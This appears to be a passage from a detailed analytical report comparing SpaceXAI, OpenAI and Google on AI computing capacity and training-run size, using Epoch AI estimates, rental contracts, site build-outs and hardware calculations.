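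Its rivals plan larger sites. In Epoch AI's ranking of sites by planned IT power, Colossus 2 is fifth with 1,531 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is first with 2,263 megawatts, which it should reach in 2028. In mid-2026, Epoch AI forecast that Google's Goodnight site would become the largest by computing capacity in October 2027, with 2.0 million H100e, and that Meta's Hyperion would be the largest at the start of 2028, with 3.7 million. Such forecasts can be too optimistic. The same forecast put Prometheus at 1.0 million H100e by October 2026, but in late November the site was about a quarter short of that.

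### The Grok runs

SpaceXAI has once used a record-size site for a record-size training run. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP to train, which made it the largest known run until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. xAI trained it on Colossus 1, a cluster of about 200,000 GPUs, according to *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

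The estimate is plausible under the hardware formula. If all 200,000 GPUs were H100s running at 16-bit precision and 35 percent utilization, they would need about 84 days to perform 5×10^26 operations. Half as many would need about five and a half months. The total parameter count, about 3 trillion for both Grok 4 and its predecessor, Grok 3, is not enough to check the estimate by calculating compute from the model's specifications.

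Grok 4 remained the largest known run while Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all built sites bigger than Colossus 1, so the owner of the largest site was not the developer with the largest known run. Either no larger run took place at those sites in that time, or one did and outsiders did not learn of it.

SpaceXAI's recent models are smaller than Grok 4, even though its computing capacity has grown. Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 4, and Grok 4.6 has 2 trillion. Speed is a good reason to keep a model small, and Musk expected Grok 4.6 to answer almost as quickly as Grok 4.5. A smaller model can still take more computation to train if it learns from enough data, so these figures don't prove that the training runs shrank. But they do mean that the case for SpaceXAI as the current leader in training, rather than in construction, depends heavily on Grok 5.

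According to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4, and would work with text, images, video and audio. He gave it about a 10 percent chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI). The plan was to release it in the first quarter of 2026.

On April 8, after that date had passed, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including two with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. He did not say which would become Grok 5. Colossus 2 had about 220,000 GPUs at the time. An equal split would have given each model about 31,000 GPUs, with less than half the computing capacity of the cluster that trained Grok 4. The largest models presumably got more, but they still shared the site with the other runs.

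In May, SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). In August, Musk said the training data would include everything SpaceX had generated in 25 years. In December, he said engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the training, reinforcement learning and inference software in C and C++, which may explain some of the delay.

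Grok 5 had not been released by early December, and several versions of Grok 4.8 were in beta testing. On November 10, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would surpass it, perhaps in two or three months, which would be January or February 2027. 凤凰网 points out that SpaceXAI has not announced Grok 5's final parameter count, how many of those parameters are active, or how much computation its training takes.

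### The tenants at Colossus 2

The main objection to this case is that SpaceXAI shares the site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and Cursor as users of Colossus 2 too. *SpaceX is leasing AI compute to Reflection, too* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Reflection, a startup that develops open models, also rents capacity there. SpaceX has signed a merger agreement with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, so Cursor's share may soon count as SpaceX's own, but Anthropic and Reflection are competitors.

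On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, the older site, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that the deal also covered part of Colossus 2. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the deal runs for three years and that either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

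SpaceX's final prospectus, in June, put Anthropic's total at about 325,000 GPUs. If that included all 230,000 chips that robonomics assumes are at Colossus 1, the other 95,000 were at Colossus 2. That would be about a fifth of the roughly 440,000 GPUs there in June, so SpaceXAI would still have had most of the site.

The two companies then expanded the deal. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's prospectus with the one Anthropic filed on October 26 for its own listing. Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December. Over the full term, Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion.

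SpaceX has also rented chips to Google. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, gives the size of that deal. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX had to deliver the chips by September 30, and until then Google could take fewer or withdraw. SpaceX's contract with Reflection runs through 2029 and is worth up to $6.3 billion, according to *SpaceX is leasing AI compute to Reflection, too*.

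| Customer | GPUs | Monthly fee at full capacity | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | about 325,000 | $1.25 billion | after the first three months |
| Anthropic, October terms | – | about $3.1 billion | from January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Google | about 110,000 | $920 million | after December 31, 2026 |
| Reflection | – | $150 million | – |

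The fees allow a rough estimate of how many chips SpaceXAI has left. Google's price is about $8,400 per GPU per month. If Anthropic pays the same rate for the capacity it added after June, the extra $1.85 billion a month rents about 220,000 GPUs, and Reflection's $150 million rents about 18,000. If all of these are at Colossus 2, along with the 95,000 that Anthropic already had there, the tenants would have about 333,000 of the site's GPUs. Epoch AI's late-November figure for the site's capacity corresponds to about 583,000 GPUs, which would leave about 250,000 for SpaceXAI and Cursor.

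If Google's 110,000 chips are also at Colossus 2, the remainder falls to 140,000. Epoch AI does not list Google as a user of the site, so those chips may be elsewhere, or SpaceX may not have delivered them.

On this estimate, SpaceXAI's share is between 350,000 and 630,000 H100e. Each of the next four sites in the ranking has a total capacity above 630,000 H100e, and one of them, New Carlisle, serves only Anthropic.

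The price is the weakest assumption. Anthropic paid an average of only about $3,800 per GPU under the June terms, which covered many older chips. At that price, its extra spending would rent about 480,000 more GPUs, and the tenants would have all of Colossus 2. Some of the new capacity may instead be in the Southaven buildings, which would leave SpaceXAI with more of the main site. Anthropic's expansion had at least begun by the autumn. SpaceX's third-quarter accounts show one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paying about $1.68 billion a month, well above the full June rate.

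The rentals don't rule out a record run. Under the same assumptions as before (90 days at 35 percent utilization), 140,000 GPUs would perform about 9.5×10^26 operations, roughly twice the estimate for Grok 4, and 250,000 would perform about 1.7×10^27, roughly three times the estimate. But SpaceXAI would have to use every chip it kept to train one model for the full 90 days. It also needs chips to serve its users, who were generating about 10 billion images and more than 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, and it has given Anthropic the use of all of Colossus 1.

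SpaceX responds that it rents out only the capacity it can spare. *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year* (2026) reports that Musk said the company turned out not to need all of the two sites' capacity. In its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026), SpaceX describes the deal as a way to earn money from "unused compute capacity" that it can later reassign to its own projects. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Musk wrote in May that the short notice period was SpaceX's idea and that if computing power became scarce, the company "might need it back".

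This is a reasonable defense of the business, but a developer that needed all its chips would not have this much spare capacity. The rented chips may not be training anyone's models, either. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, wrote in May that the company would use the Colossus chips for inference.

The October terms also make it harder for SpaceX to take the chips back quickly. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that SpaceX could end one of its agreements with Anthropic by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Musk most recently forecast that Grok 5 would arrive before either date, so SpaceXAI will probably have to finish it on the chips it has kept.

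## The case for OpenAI: the largest estimated training run

OpenAI's largest site has about 30 percent less computing capacity than Colossus 2, but the case for OpenAI rests on a training run it has already finished. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, has the highest estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of AI models. Our World in Data puts it at about 9.4×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4.

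The argument is that a computing site shows only how large a training run its owner could attempt, and that SpaceXAI has not yet released a model that outsiders believe took more computation than Grok 4.

### Where the estimate comes from

Our World in Data gives the figure for Astra without a derivation or a confidence rating. Epoch AI probably estimated it from the hardware, because the other standard method requires the number of active parameters, and OpenAI has not disclosed even the total number, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI had previously used the hardware method for Grok 3. Its database table *Compute-intensive models* lists that model at 4.64×10^26 FLOP, an estimate that relies on the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

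The missing rating affects how likely it is that Astra's run was larger than Grok 4's. If Epoch AI rates the Astra estimate "confident", the true value should be between about 3×10^26 and 2.8×10^27 nine times out of ten, a range that includes the figure for Grok 4. Assuming the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that Astra's run was larger is about 75 percent if both estimates are rated "confident" and a little over 60 percent if both are rated "likely".

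Astra's figure is also a small increase by the standards of the past few years. The highest estimate has only doubled in the roughly 19 months since Grok 3 came out in February 2025. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for leading language models since 2020, it would have grown roughly twelvefold. Either growth has slowed sharply, or some developer has done a larger run that outsiders haven't been able to estimate.

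### What OpenAI has disclosed

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told reporters that the model came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman gave the same figure in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. When asked, he declined to discuss whether OpenAI had pretrained a new model from scratch or would release any details about the size. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has dozens of test scores but no chip count, training duration or model size.

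Jensen Huang's similar count is hardly independent confirmation. Nvidia sold the chips, and Huang probably got the number used from OpenAI or from the chips' owner. Nvidia and OpenAI also both benefit from impressive numbers. PC Gamer pointed out that the launch came amid rumors of an OpenAI stock market listing.

Even if the GPU count is correct, the size of the run is uncertain because Brockman did not say whether Astra's training used all the GPUs from beginning to end. A developer might use a whole cluster for pretraining and only part of it for reinforcement learning, or add chips along the way. In either case, multiplying the highest number of chips by the full duration would overestimate the total.

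It is also unclear what the total includes. Brockman told Stratechery that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", and Axios reported that OpenAI had, for the first time, given other models a significant role in supervising the training. Running those models also takes computation, so an estimate that includes it will be larger than one that counts only Astra's own operations.

### How long the run would have taken

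The hardware formula can be turned around to check whether the estimate is reasonable:

time = size of run ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization)

For 100,000 GB200s using 16-bit numbers at 35 percent utilization:

9.4×10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 10.7 million seconds, or 124 days

That is somewhat longer than GPT-4's 90 to 100 days and much shorter than the practical limit of about nine months. But other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers.

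| GPUs | Number format | Utilization | Days needed for 9.4×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16-bit | 35% | 124 |
| 100,000 | 16-bit | 30% | 145 |
| 100,000 | 16-bit | 50% | 87 |
| 150,000 | 16-bit | 35% | 83 |
| 100,000 | 8-bit | 35% | 62 |
| 100,000 | 8-bit | 30% | 73 |

The last row follows a calculation in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* for a hypothetical cluster of 3.7 million GB200s. It assumes a total speed of 2×10^22 operations per second, which corresponds to 8-bit numbers, and 30 percent utilization for about 100 days. If OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 GPUs under those conditions for 100 days, the run would have used about 1.3×10^27 operations, well above the published estimate.

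By this calculation, Astra's chips account for little of its apparent lead over Grok 4. The 100,000 GB200s have a combined peak speed only about 25 percent higher than that of 200,000 H100s, roughly what xAI had for Grok 4. At 35 percent utilization, the Grok 4 estimate implies 84 days of training and the Astra estimate implies 124. The ranking therefore depends mostly on how long each run lasted and how efficiently the chips worked, and OpenAI has published neither figure for Astra.

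The number of chips fits an earlier forecast. In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The standard chip at the time was the H100, and 100,000 GB200s equal about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 had taken less.

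### The Abilene site

OpenAI's "Stargate site in Texas" is almost certainly Abilene, the flagship of Stargate, a program to build very large data centers for OpenAI. Crusoe built the site, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* (2026) reports that Oracle will also own the hardware at most of the other American Stargate sites, and that the Japanese investor SoftBank will own it at two of them, but all the sites will serve OpenAI.

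The site has eight buildings of equal power, each with about 50,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates when they began operating. The GPU counts in the table follow from its figures.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 | 50,000 |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
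| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 | 202,000 |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 | 302,000 |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 403,000 |

From late December to late May, the site had about 101,000 GPUs, which closely matches Brockman's "more than 100,000". This is the best evidence that the executives were counting single GPUs rather than superchips with two GPUs each. A run on 100,000 superchips would have needed four buildings. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI had four buildings for only 103 days before it released Astra, and it would have had to finish the run and test the model in that time.

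The dates also limit the size of the run. The second building opened 253 days before the release. If 101,000 GPUs had trained Astra for that whole period, at 16-bit precision and 35 percent utilization, they would have performed about 1.9×10^27 operations, twice the estimate. The real total should be lower, because OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety testing.

Unofficial dates suggest that the run took up much of this period. *GPT 6*, a page on the commentary site LifeArchitect, says training began around January 2026, pretraining ended around July, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. The page is weak evidence, and its dates are approximate. If pretraining did last six months on 100,000 GPUs, a total of 9.4×10^26 FLOP would mean a utilization of about 24 percent, which is below the usual range. That would suggest that the estimate is too low or that Astra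 did not have all the chips the whole time. Artificial Analysis lists April 2026 as the cutoff for Astra's training data, so some of the training must have happened after that.

If Astra's training began in January, it also had to share the site with at least one other model. According to the website CalcSnippets, OpenAI said on April 29, 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. Only one building was operating before late December, so GPT-5.5 either trained mostly on that building's 50,000 GPUs or used some of the same chips as Astra in early 2026.

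The site is now much larger. Huang mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for OpenAI's next models, according to PC Gamer. Epoch AI estimates almost exactly that number for all eight buildings. The whole site could repeat the run in 31 days, under the assumptions used for Astra (16-bit numbers and 35 percent utilization).

The evidence for the last two buildings, which make up a quarter of Abilene's estimated capacity, is weaker than for the others. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts to its customer, but it gave no date for the rest. Epoch AI's estimate for them depends on a comparison with Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 3 had taken another seven months, so Building 8 would be ready in early November. But Epoch AI's own timeline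 lists Building 3 as opening on May 23, eight months after the September image, which would mean late November for Building 8.

Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user of Abilene. Judging by its rental fees, SpaceXAI has kept only about 350,000 to 630,000 H100e at Colossus 2 for itself. The six buildings that Oracle says it has delivered at Abilene would alone give OpenAI more than that. OpenAI may therefore have more computing capacity in one place for its own use than any other developer.

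### OpenAI's whole fleet

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity, measured in power, over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into H100 equivalents (H100e) in several steps.

For 2025, the calculation starts with OpenAI's figure of 1,900 megawatts and allows up to 50 megawatts either way for rounding. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent probability that OpenAI meant IT power, which technology companies usually quote. If OpenAI meant facility power, the fleet would total just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. After a small adjustment for possible errors in OpenAI's figure, the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

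The next step is to estimate which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips stay in the fleet and that each year's additions have the same mix as Nvidia's sales. It allows between half a quarter and two quarters for the chips to go from sale to operation. For the end of 2025, this gives about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every newer Blackwell chip. Using the power and speed of an H100 and a GB200:

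power: 1.48 × 1,453 W + 2,090 W ≈ 4,240 W

computing capacity: 1.48 × 1.00 H100e + 2.53 H100e = 4.01 H100e

This comes to about 945 H100e per megawatt, or 1.84 million H100e for 1,950 megawatts. The full model also includes A100s, an older chip that does less work per watt, and its central estimate is 1.74 million.

The assumption about the chip mix is the hardest to check. OpenAI had more computing capacity per megawatt than estimated if it received its Blackwells earlier than Nvidia's other customers did, and less if it received them later.

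Epoch AI checked the result with a separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From these totals, it estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divided that rate by the price of renting an H100e at the time.

| End of year | Disclosed power (GW) | Estimate from power (H100e) | Estimate from spending (H100e) |
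|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,740,000 (1,250,000–2,190,000) | 1,640,000 (1,140,000–2,410,000) |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals. The two estimates for 2025 differ by only 6 percent, which is reassuring because one is based on power and the other on spending. For 2024, the spending estimate is about 30 percent higher. Epoch AI prefers the power estimates because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, while using annual spending requires assuming how it was spread across the year.

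These totals probably leave out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that including those chips could raise the totals by as much as 25 percent. It makes sense to exclude them when comparing training capacity, because OpenAI may be unable to reassign them to research. OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue from them since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

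The two Abilene buildings operating at the end of 2025 held about 15 percent of OpenAI's fleet. The company could therefore have used all the chips there for Astra and still served its roughly one billion users from other sites.

### The five largest American developers

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026. The estimates include all the chips that each developer used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

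| Developer | Computing capacity (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's central estimate is 10 percent higher than Google DeepMind's, but the range for DeepMind extends well below and well above OpenAI's. Outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. If the two estimates are independent and their errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI had the larger fleet is only about 60 percent. Even the ranges are partly guesswork, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), because researchers have to choose how uncertain each input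 is.

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is clearer. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, although its estimate for Anthropic relies heavily on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors.

All of these figures are a year old, and nobody has published a comparable table for late 2026. OpenAI has added about 764,000 H100e at Abilene alone since December 2025, which would bring its total to around 2.5 million if it kept its other chips and added none elsewhere. It has almost certainly added more, since Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

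Anthropic's computing spending is growing fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 80 percent of the $12.5 billion a quarter that OpenAI has committed to spend on average that year. In 2025 as a whole, Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI. One quarter's actual spending is not strictly comparable with a planned annual total, but the gap has clearly narrowed.

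Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with a combined capacity of 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025. Some of those chips will go to other companies, including Anthropic.

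## The case for Google: many sites and its own chips

The case for Google is that it owns more AI chips than any other company and can use several sites for one training run, so a ranking of single sites understates what it could train. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. However, none of the five largest sites belongs to Google, and none of its models has the highest estimated training compute.

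Three quarters of that capacity was in Google's own TPUs, which make its computing cheaper. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a TPUv7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. OpenAI also pays its cloud providers a profit margin, which Google avoids by using its own data centers.

How much this helps Google train a single model depends on how well distant sites can work together, and on how many of the chips go to its AI lab, Google DeepMind.

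### Seventeen campuses

In mid-2026, Epoch AI's database listed 17 Google campuses, all in the United States. Fourteen were operating by mid-June, with a total capacity of about 1.8 million H100e. That was 1.6 times the capacity of Colossus 2 at the time, although Google's largest campus, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had little more than a quarter of Colossus 2's capacity.

Some of the campuses are close together. The table groups those within about 100 kilometers of one another in two regions.

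| Google campuses | Computing capacity, mid-June 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster (Ohio) | 520,000 |
| Council Bluffs, Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln (Iowa and Nebraska) | 510,000 |
| Pryor (Oklahoma) | 310,000 |
| Six other campuses | 490,000 |
| All 14 operating campuses | 1,820,000 |

Each of the two regional groups had about as much capacity as Stargate Abilene that month. But each group's total covers several campuses, so it can't be treated as the size of a single cluster. The campuses opened at different times, so they probably hold several generations of TPU, and many of the chips serve Google's products and cloud customers. The links between campuses are also much slower than those inside a building.

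However, the database may leave out most of Google's fleet. At the end of 2025, the listed campuses had about 940,000 H100e, while Epoch AI estimated 3.4 million for all of Google's working chips. Either nearly three quarters of the fleet was elsewhere, or the fleet estimate is too high.

Google may eventually lead the ranking of single sites too. Epoch AI forecasts that the Goodnight campus in Texas will have 2.0 million H100e by October 2027, more than all 14 campuses had in June 2026. Goodnight had only about 120,000 H100e then, so it would have to grow almost seventeenfold in 16 months.

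### How one run can use several sites

After each batch, the software calculates adjustments to the parameters, called gradients. Training across sites usually relies on data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch. The sites then exchange and average their gradients, so that every copy makes the same adjustment before the next step begins.

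The traffic depends on the size of the model. Take a model with 2 trillion parameters, trained at two sites, with two bytes for each gradient. At every step, each site has to send the other 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits. Suppose that the link carries 10 terabits a second in each direction and that the calculations for one step take 10 seconds:

time to exchange gradients = 32 ÷ 10 = 3.2 seconds

share of time spent waiting = 3.2 ÷ (10 + 3.2) ≈ 24 percent

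A link five times as fast would reduce the wait to about 6 percent. Distance matters less here than bandwidth, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 5 milliseconds. But a fast link costs more the longer it is.

Distance matters much more if the sites split a single copy of the model, an approach called model parallelism. The chips then have to pass intermediate results to one another at every layer. A thousand such exchanges per step, each delayed by 5 milliseconds, would add 5 seconds to the 10 seconds of calculation. Developers therefore keep this traffic within a building or a smaller group of chips.

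Engineers can reduce the waiting in several ways:

- They can store each gradient in one byte, which halves the traffic but makes the adjustments less precise.
- They can send the gradients for some layers while the chips are still calculating the rest.
- They can use larger batches, so the sites exchange gradients less often. Beyond a certain size, larger batches teach the model less per token.
- They can let each site take many steps alone before the copies are merged. This reduces the traffic most, but the copies drift apart in the meantime, and the model may learn less from the same amount of computation.

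Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because a site can generate attempts at tasks with only an occasional update of the parameters.

Companies accept these difficulties mainly because the power available to a single campus is limited. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* treats training in several regions as a way around that limit, but assumes that one company could gather only about 10 to 40 percent of the existing supply for a distributed run.

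### What Google and Microsoft have done

Google has trained across sites since its first Gemini models. Google's *Gemini* (2023) describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, on TPUv4 chips in multiple data centers. The team grouped the chips into "superpods" of 4,096, using model parallelism within each superpod and data parallelism between them. All the superpods finished each training step together.

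A run like this slows or stops when any part of it fails, and the team noted that hardware failures increase in proportion to the number of chips. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Training Gemini*, Google kept spare chips in each superpod so that it could replace faulty ones quickly.

Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5 in 2025, training it on several pods of 8,960 newer TPUs each in more than one data center. It did not disclose how many pods it used in either run or how far apart the data centers were. They could have been close together in Ohio or Iowa, so these runs don't prove that Google can combine campuses across the country.

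Google has since announced a network that can connect far more chips. In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) wrote that the network, Virgo, can connect 134,000 of Google's latest training chips, the TPU 8t, in one data center, and more than a million across several sites "into a training cluster".

A group of 9,600 of the new chips performs 121×10^18 operations per second, or about 1.26×10^16 per chip. If that figure is for 4-bit numbers, as peak speeds for new chips often are, the 8-bit speed is probably about half that, and each chip is worth about 3.2 H100e. The 134,000 chips would then equal about 430,000 H100e, and a million would equal 3.2 million, almost as much computing power as all the chips Google had running at the end of 2025. Vahdat and Lohmeyer were describing what the network could support, not a run Google had carried out. When they wrote,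 in April 2026, Google did not yet offer the chips to its cloud customers.

Microsoft has similar plans. In November 2025, it announced that a dedicated fiber network would link its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometers apart, so that they could work on the same training jobs. Epoch AI estimates that the sites had about 740,000 and 450,000 H100e in mid-June 2026. Together, that is slightly more than Colossus 2 had then. Epoch AI lists Microsoft and OpenAI as users of both sites, so the link could matter for OpenAI's runs too.

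### How much of the fleet DeepMind gets

DeepMind shares Google's chips with search, advertising and cloud customers, and Google doesn't publish DeepMind's share. Epoch AI estimates that share for the end of 2025 by taking all the chips Google had bought and subtracting those that were not yet installed or had other uses.

| Step | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips owned (H100e) | 1,230,000 | 949,000–1,580,000 |
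| TPUs owned (H100e) | 3,730,000 | 3,070,000–4,550,000 |
| Share of owned chips in operation | 69% | 55–88% |
| Operating fleet (H100e) | 3,420,000 | 2,620,000–4,550,000 |
| Google Cloud's share of the fleet | 50% | 45–55% |
| DeepMind's share of the Cloud half | 35% | 20–61% |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% |
| DeepMind's share of the whole fleet | 46% | 32–67% |
| DeepMind's computing capacity (H100e) | 1,580,000 | 1,010,000–2,550,000 |

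DeepMind gets credit for part of Google Cloud because Cloud includes most business use of Gemini. The calculation for its overall share is:

0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 0.46

The 50 percent figure is fairly solid because it comes from Google's chief financial officer, though she did not say whether it referred to power, money or computing capacity. The other two shares are largely guesses, and they cause most of the uncertainty. If the operating fleet is held at 3.42 million H100e, raising DeepMind's share from 32 to 67 percent increases its capacity from 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100e.

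Epoch AI has some indirect evidence for the guesses. Anthropic, which probably sells more AI to businesses than Google does, had less than 1 million H100e for all its inference, so business use of Gemini probably took no more than half of the Cloud chips.

The evidence for the other half of the fleet comes from the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In 2025, Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on a category of expenses that consists mainly of shared AI research and development. OpenAI's research and development cost $19 billion, and it had about 900,000 H100e for that work at the end of the year. DeepMind pays less for computing, so it could plausibly have had as much computing for research as OpenAI, or more. But the accounts don't show how much of Alphabet's spending went on chips rather than staff, data or expenses unrelated to AI.

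SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate. It puts DeepMind's training alone at about 40 percent of Google's computing capacity. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with the chief financial officer's figure. If Cloud had half the chips and DeepMind's training had 40 percent, only 10 percent would be left for Gemini's consumer users, search, advertising and everything else.

These totals include inference, so even if DeepMind had more computing capacity than OpenAI, it did not necessarily have more for training.

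### Selling chips to competitors

DeepMind's share may have changed in 2026, because Google has been selling its chips to other AI developers as well as renting them out. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, November 2025) described Anthropic's purchase of more than a gigawatt of TPUs. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, August 2026) estimated that over 20 percent of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 would go directly to Anthropic. The estimate excludes the hundreds of thousands of TPUs that Anthropic already rents from Google and those that Google has promised to rent to Anthropic and Meta.

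Kan and colleagues also put Google's backlog of TPU system sales at over $150 billion. At their price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, that is more than 4 gigawatts, over three times the current IT power of Colossus 2. They argue that Google has sold this capacity on long contracts and cannot return it to DeepMind, whereas SpaceX and Meta can reclaim the chips they rent out. They conclude that DeepMind is no longer a leading lab.

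The sales are a strong reason not to count Google's whole fleet as training capacity. They are weaker evidence that DeepMind is short of chips, because supply is growing so fast. Selling 20% of the 2 million H100e that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would leave 1.6 million. That is about as much as DeepMind's entire estimated allocation nine months earlier, although Google will rent some of it to customers. But Google's deal to rent GPUs from SpaceX suggests that its own supply doesn't meet all the demand.

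### An early prediction from Google's chips

Analysts have inferred before from Google's large fleet of chips that it would soon do the largest training runs. In August 2023, Patel and Nishball predicted in *Google Gemini Eats The World* that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining computation fivefold by the end of the year, and saw a clear path to 20 times as much by the end of 2024. They based this on how many TPUs Google was installing, and left out its many older TPUs. (The Lifeboat Foundation's repost of the article's opening has "100x" where the original page now has "20x".)

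Google announced Gemini Ultra that December. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.0×10^25 FLOP to train, compared with 2.1×10^25 for GPT-4. By those estimates, Google did overtake OpenAI, but by a factor of 2.4 instead of 5.

The Ultra estimate combines test scores with what is known about the hardware, and a rough calculation supports it. Some analysts have suggested that Ultra used 14 superpods, or about 57,000 chips. Each TPUv4 can perform 2.75×10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilization for 90 days:

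57,344 × 2.75×10^14 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.9×10^25 FLOP

The duration is a guess, and other estimates of the total go as high as 9×10^25, about 4.3 times the GPT-4 figure. Epoch AI labels its estimates for both models "low-precision". It checked its method of estimating training computation from test scores against models whose computation it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from about one to about five.

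The forecast for 2024 is harder to defend. Twenty times GPT-4's total is 4.2×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list gives a figure for only one Gemini model from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and at 1.6×10^25 it is lower than GPT-4's. xAI instead carried out a run of the predicted size at about the predicted time. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 22 times as much computation as GPT-4. When Patel and Nishball made their forecast, xAI was less than two months old and had not built Colossus 1.

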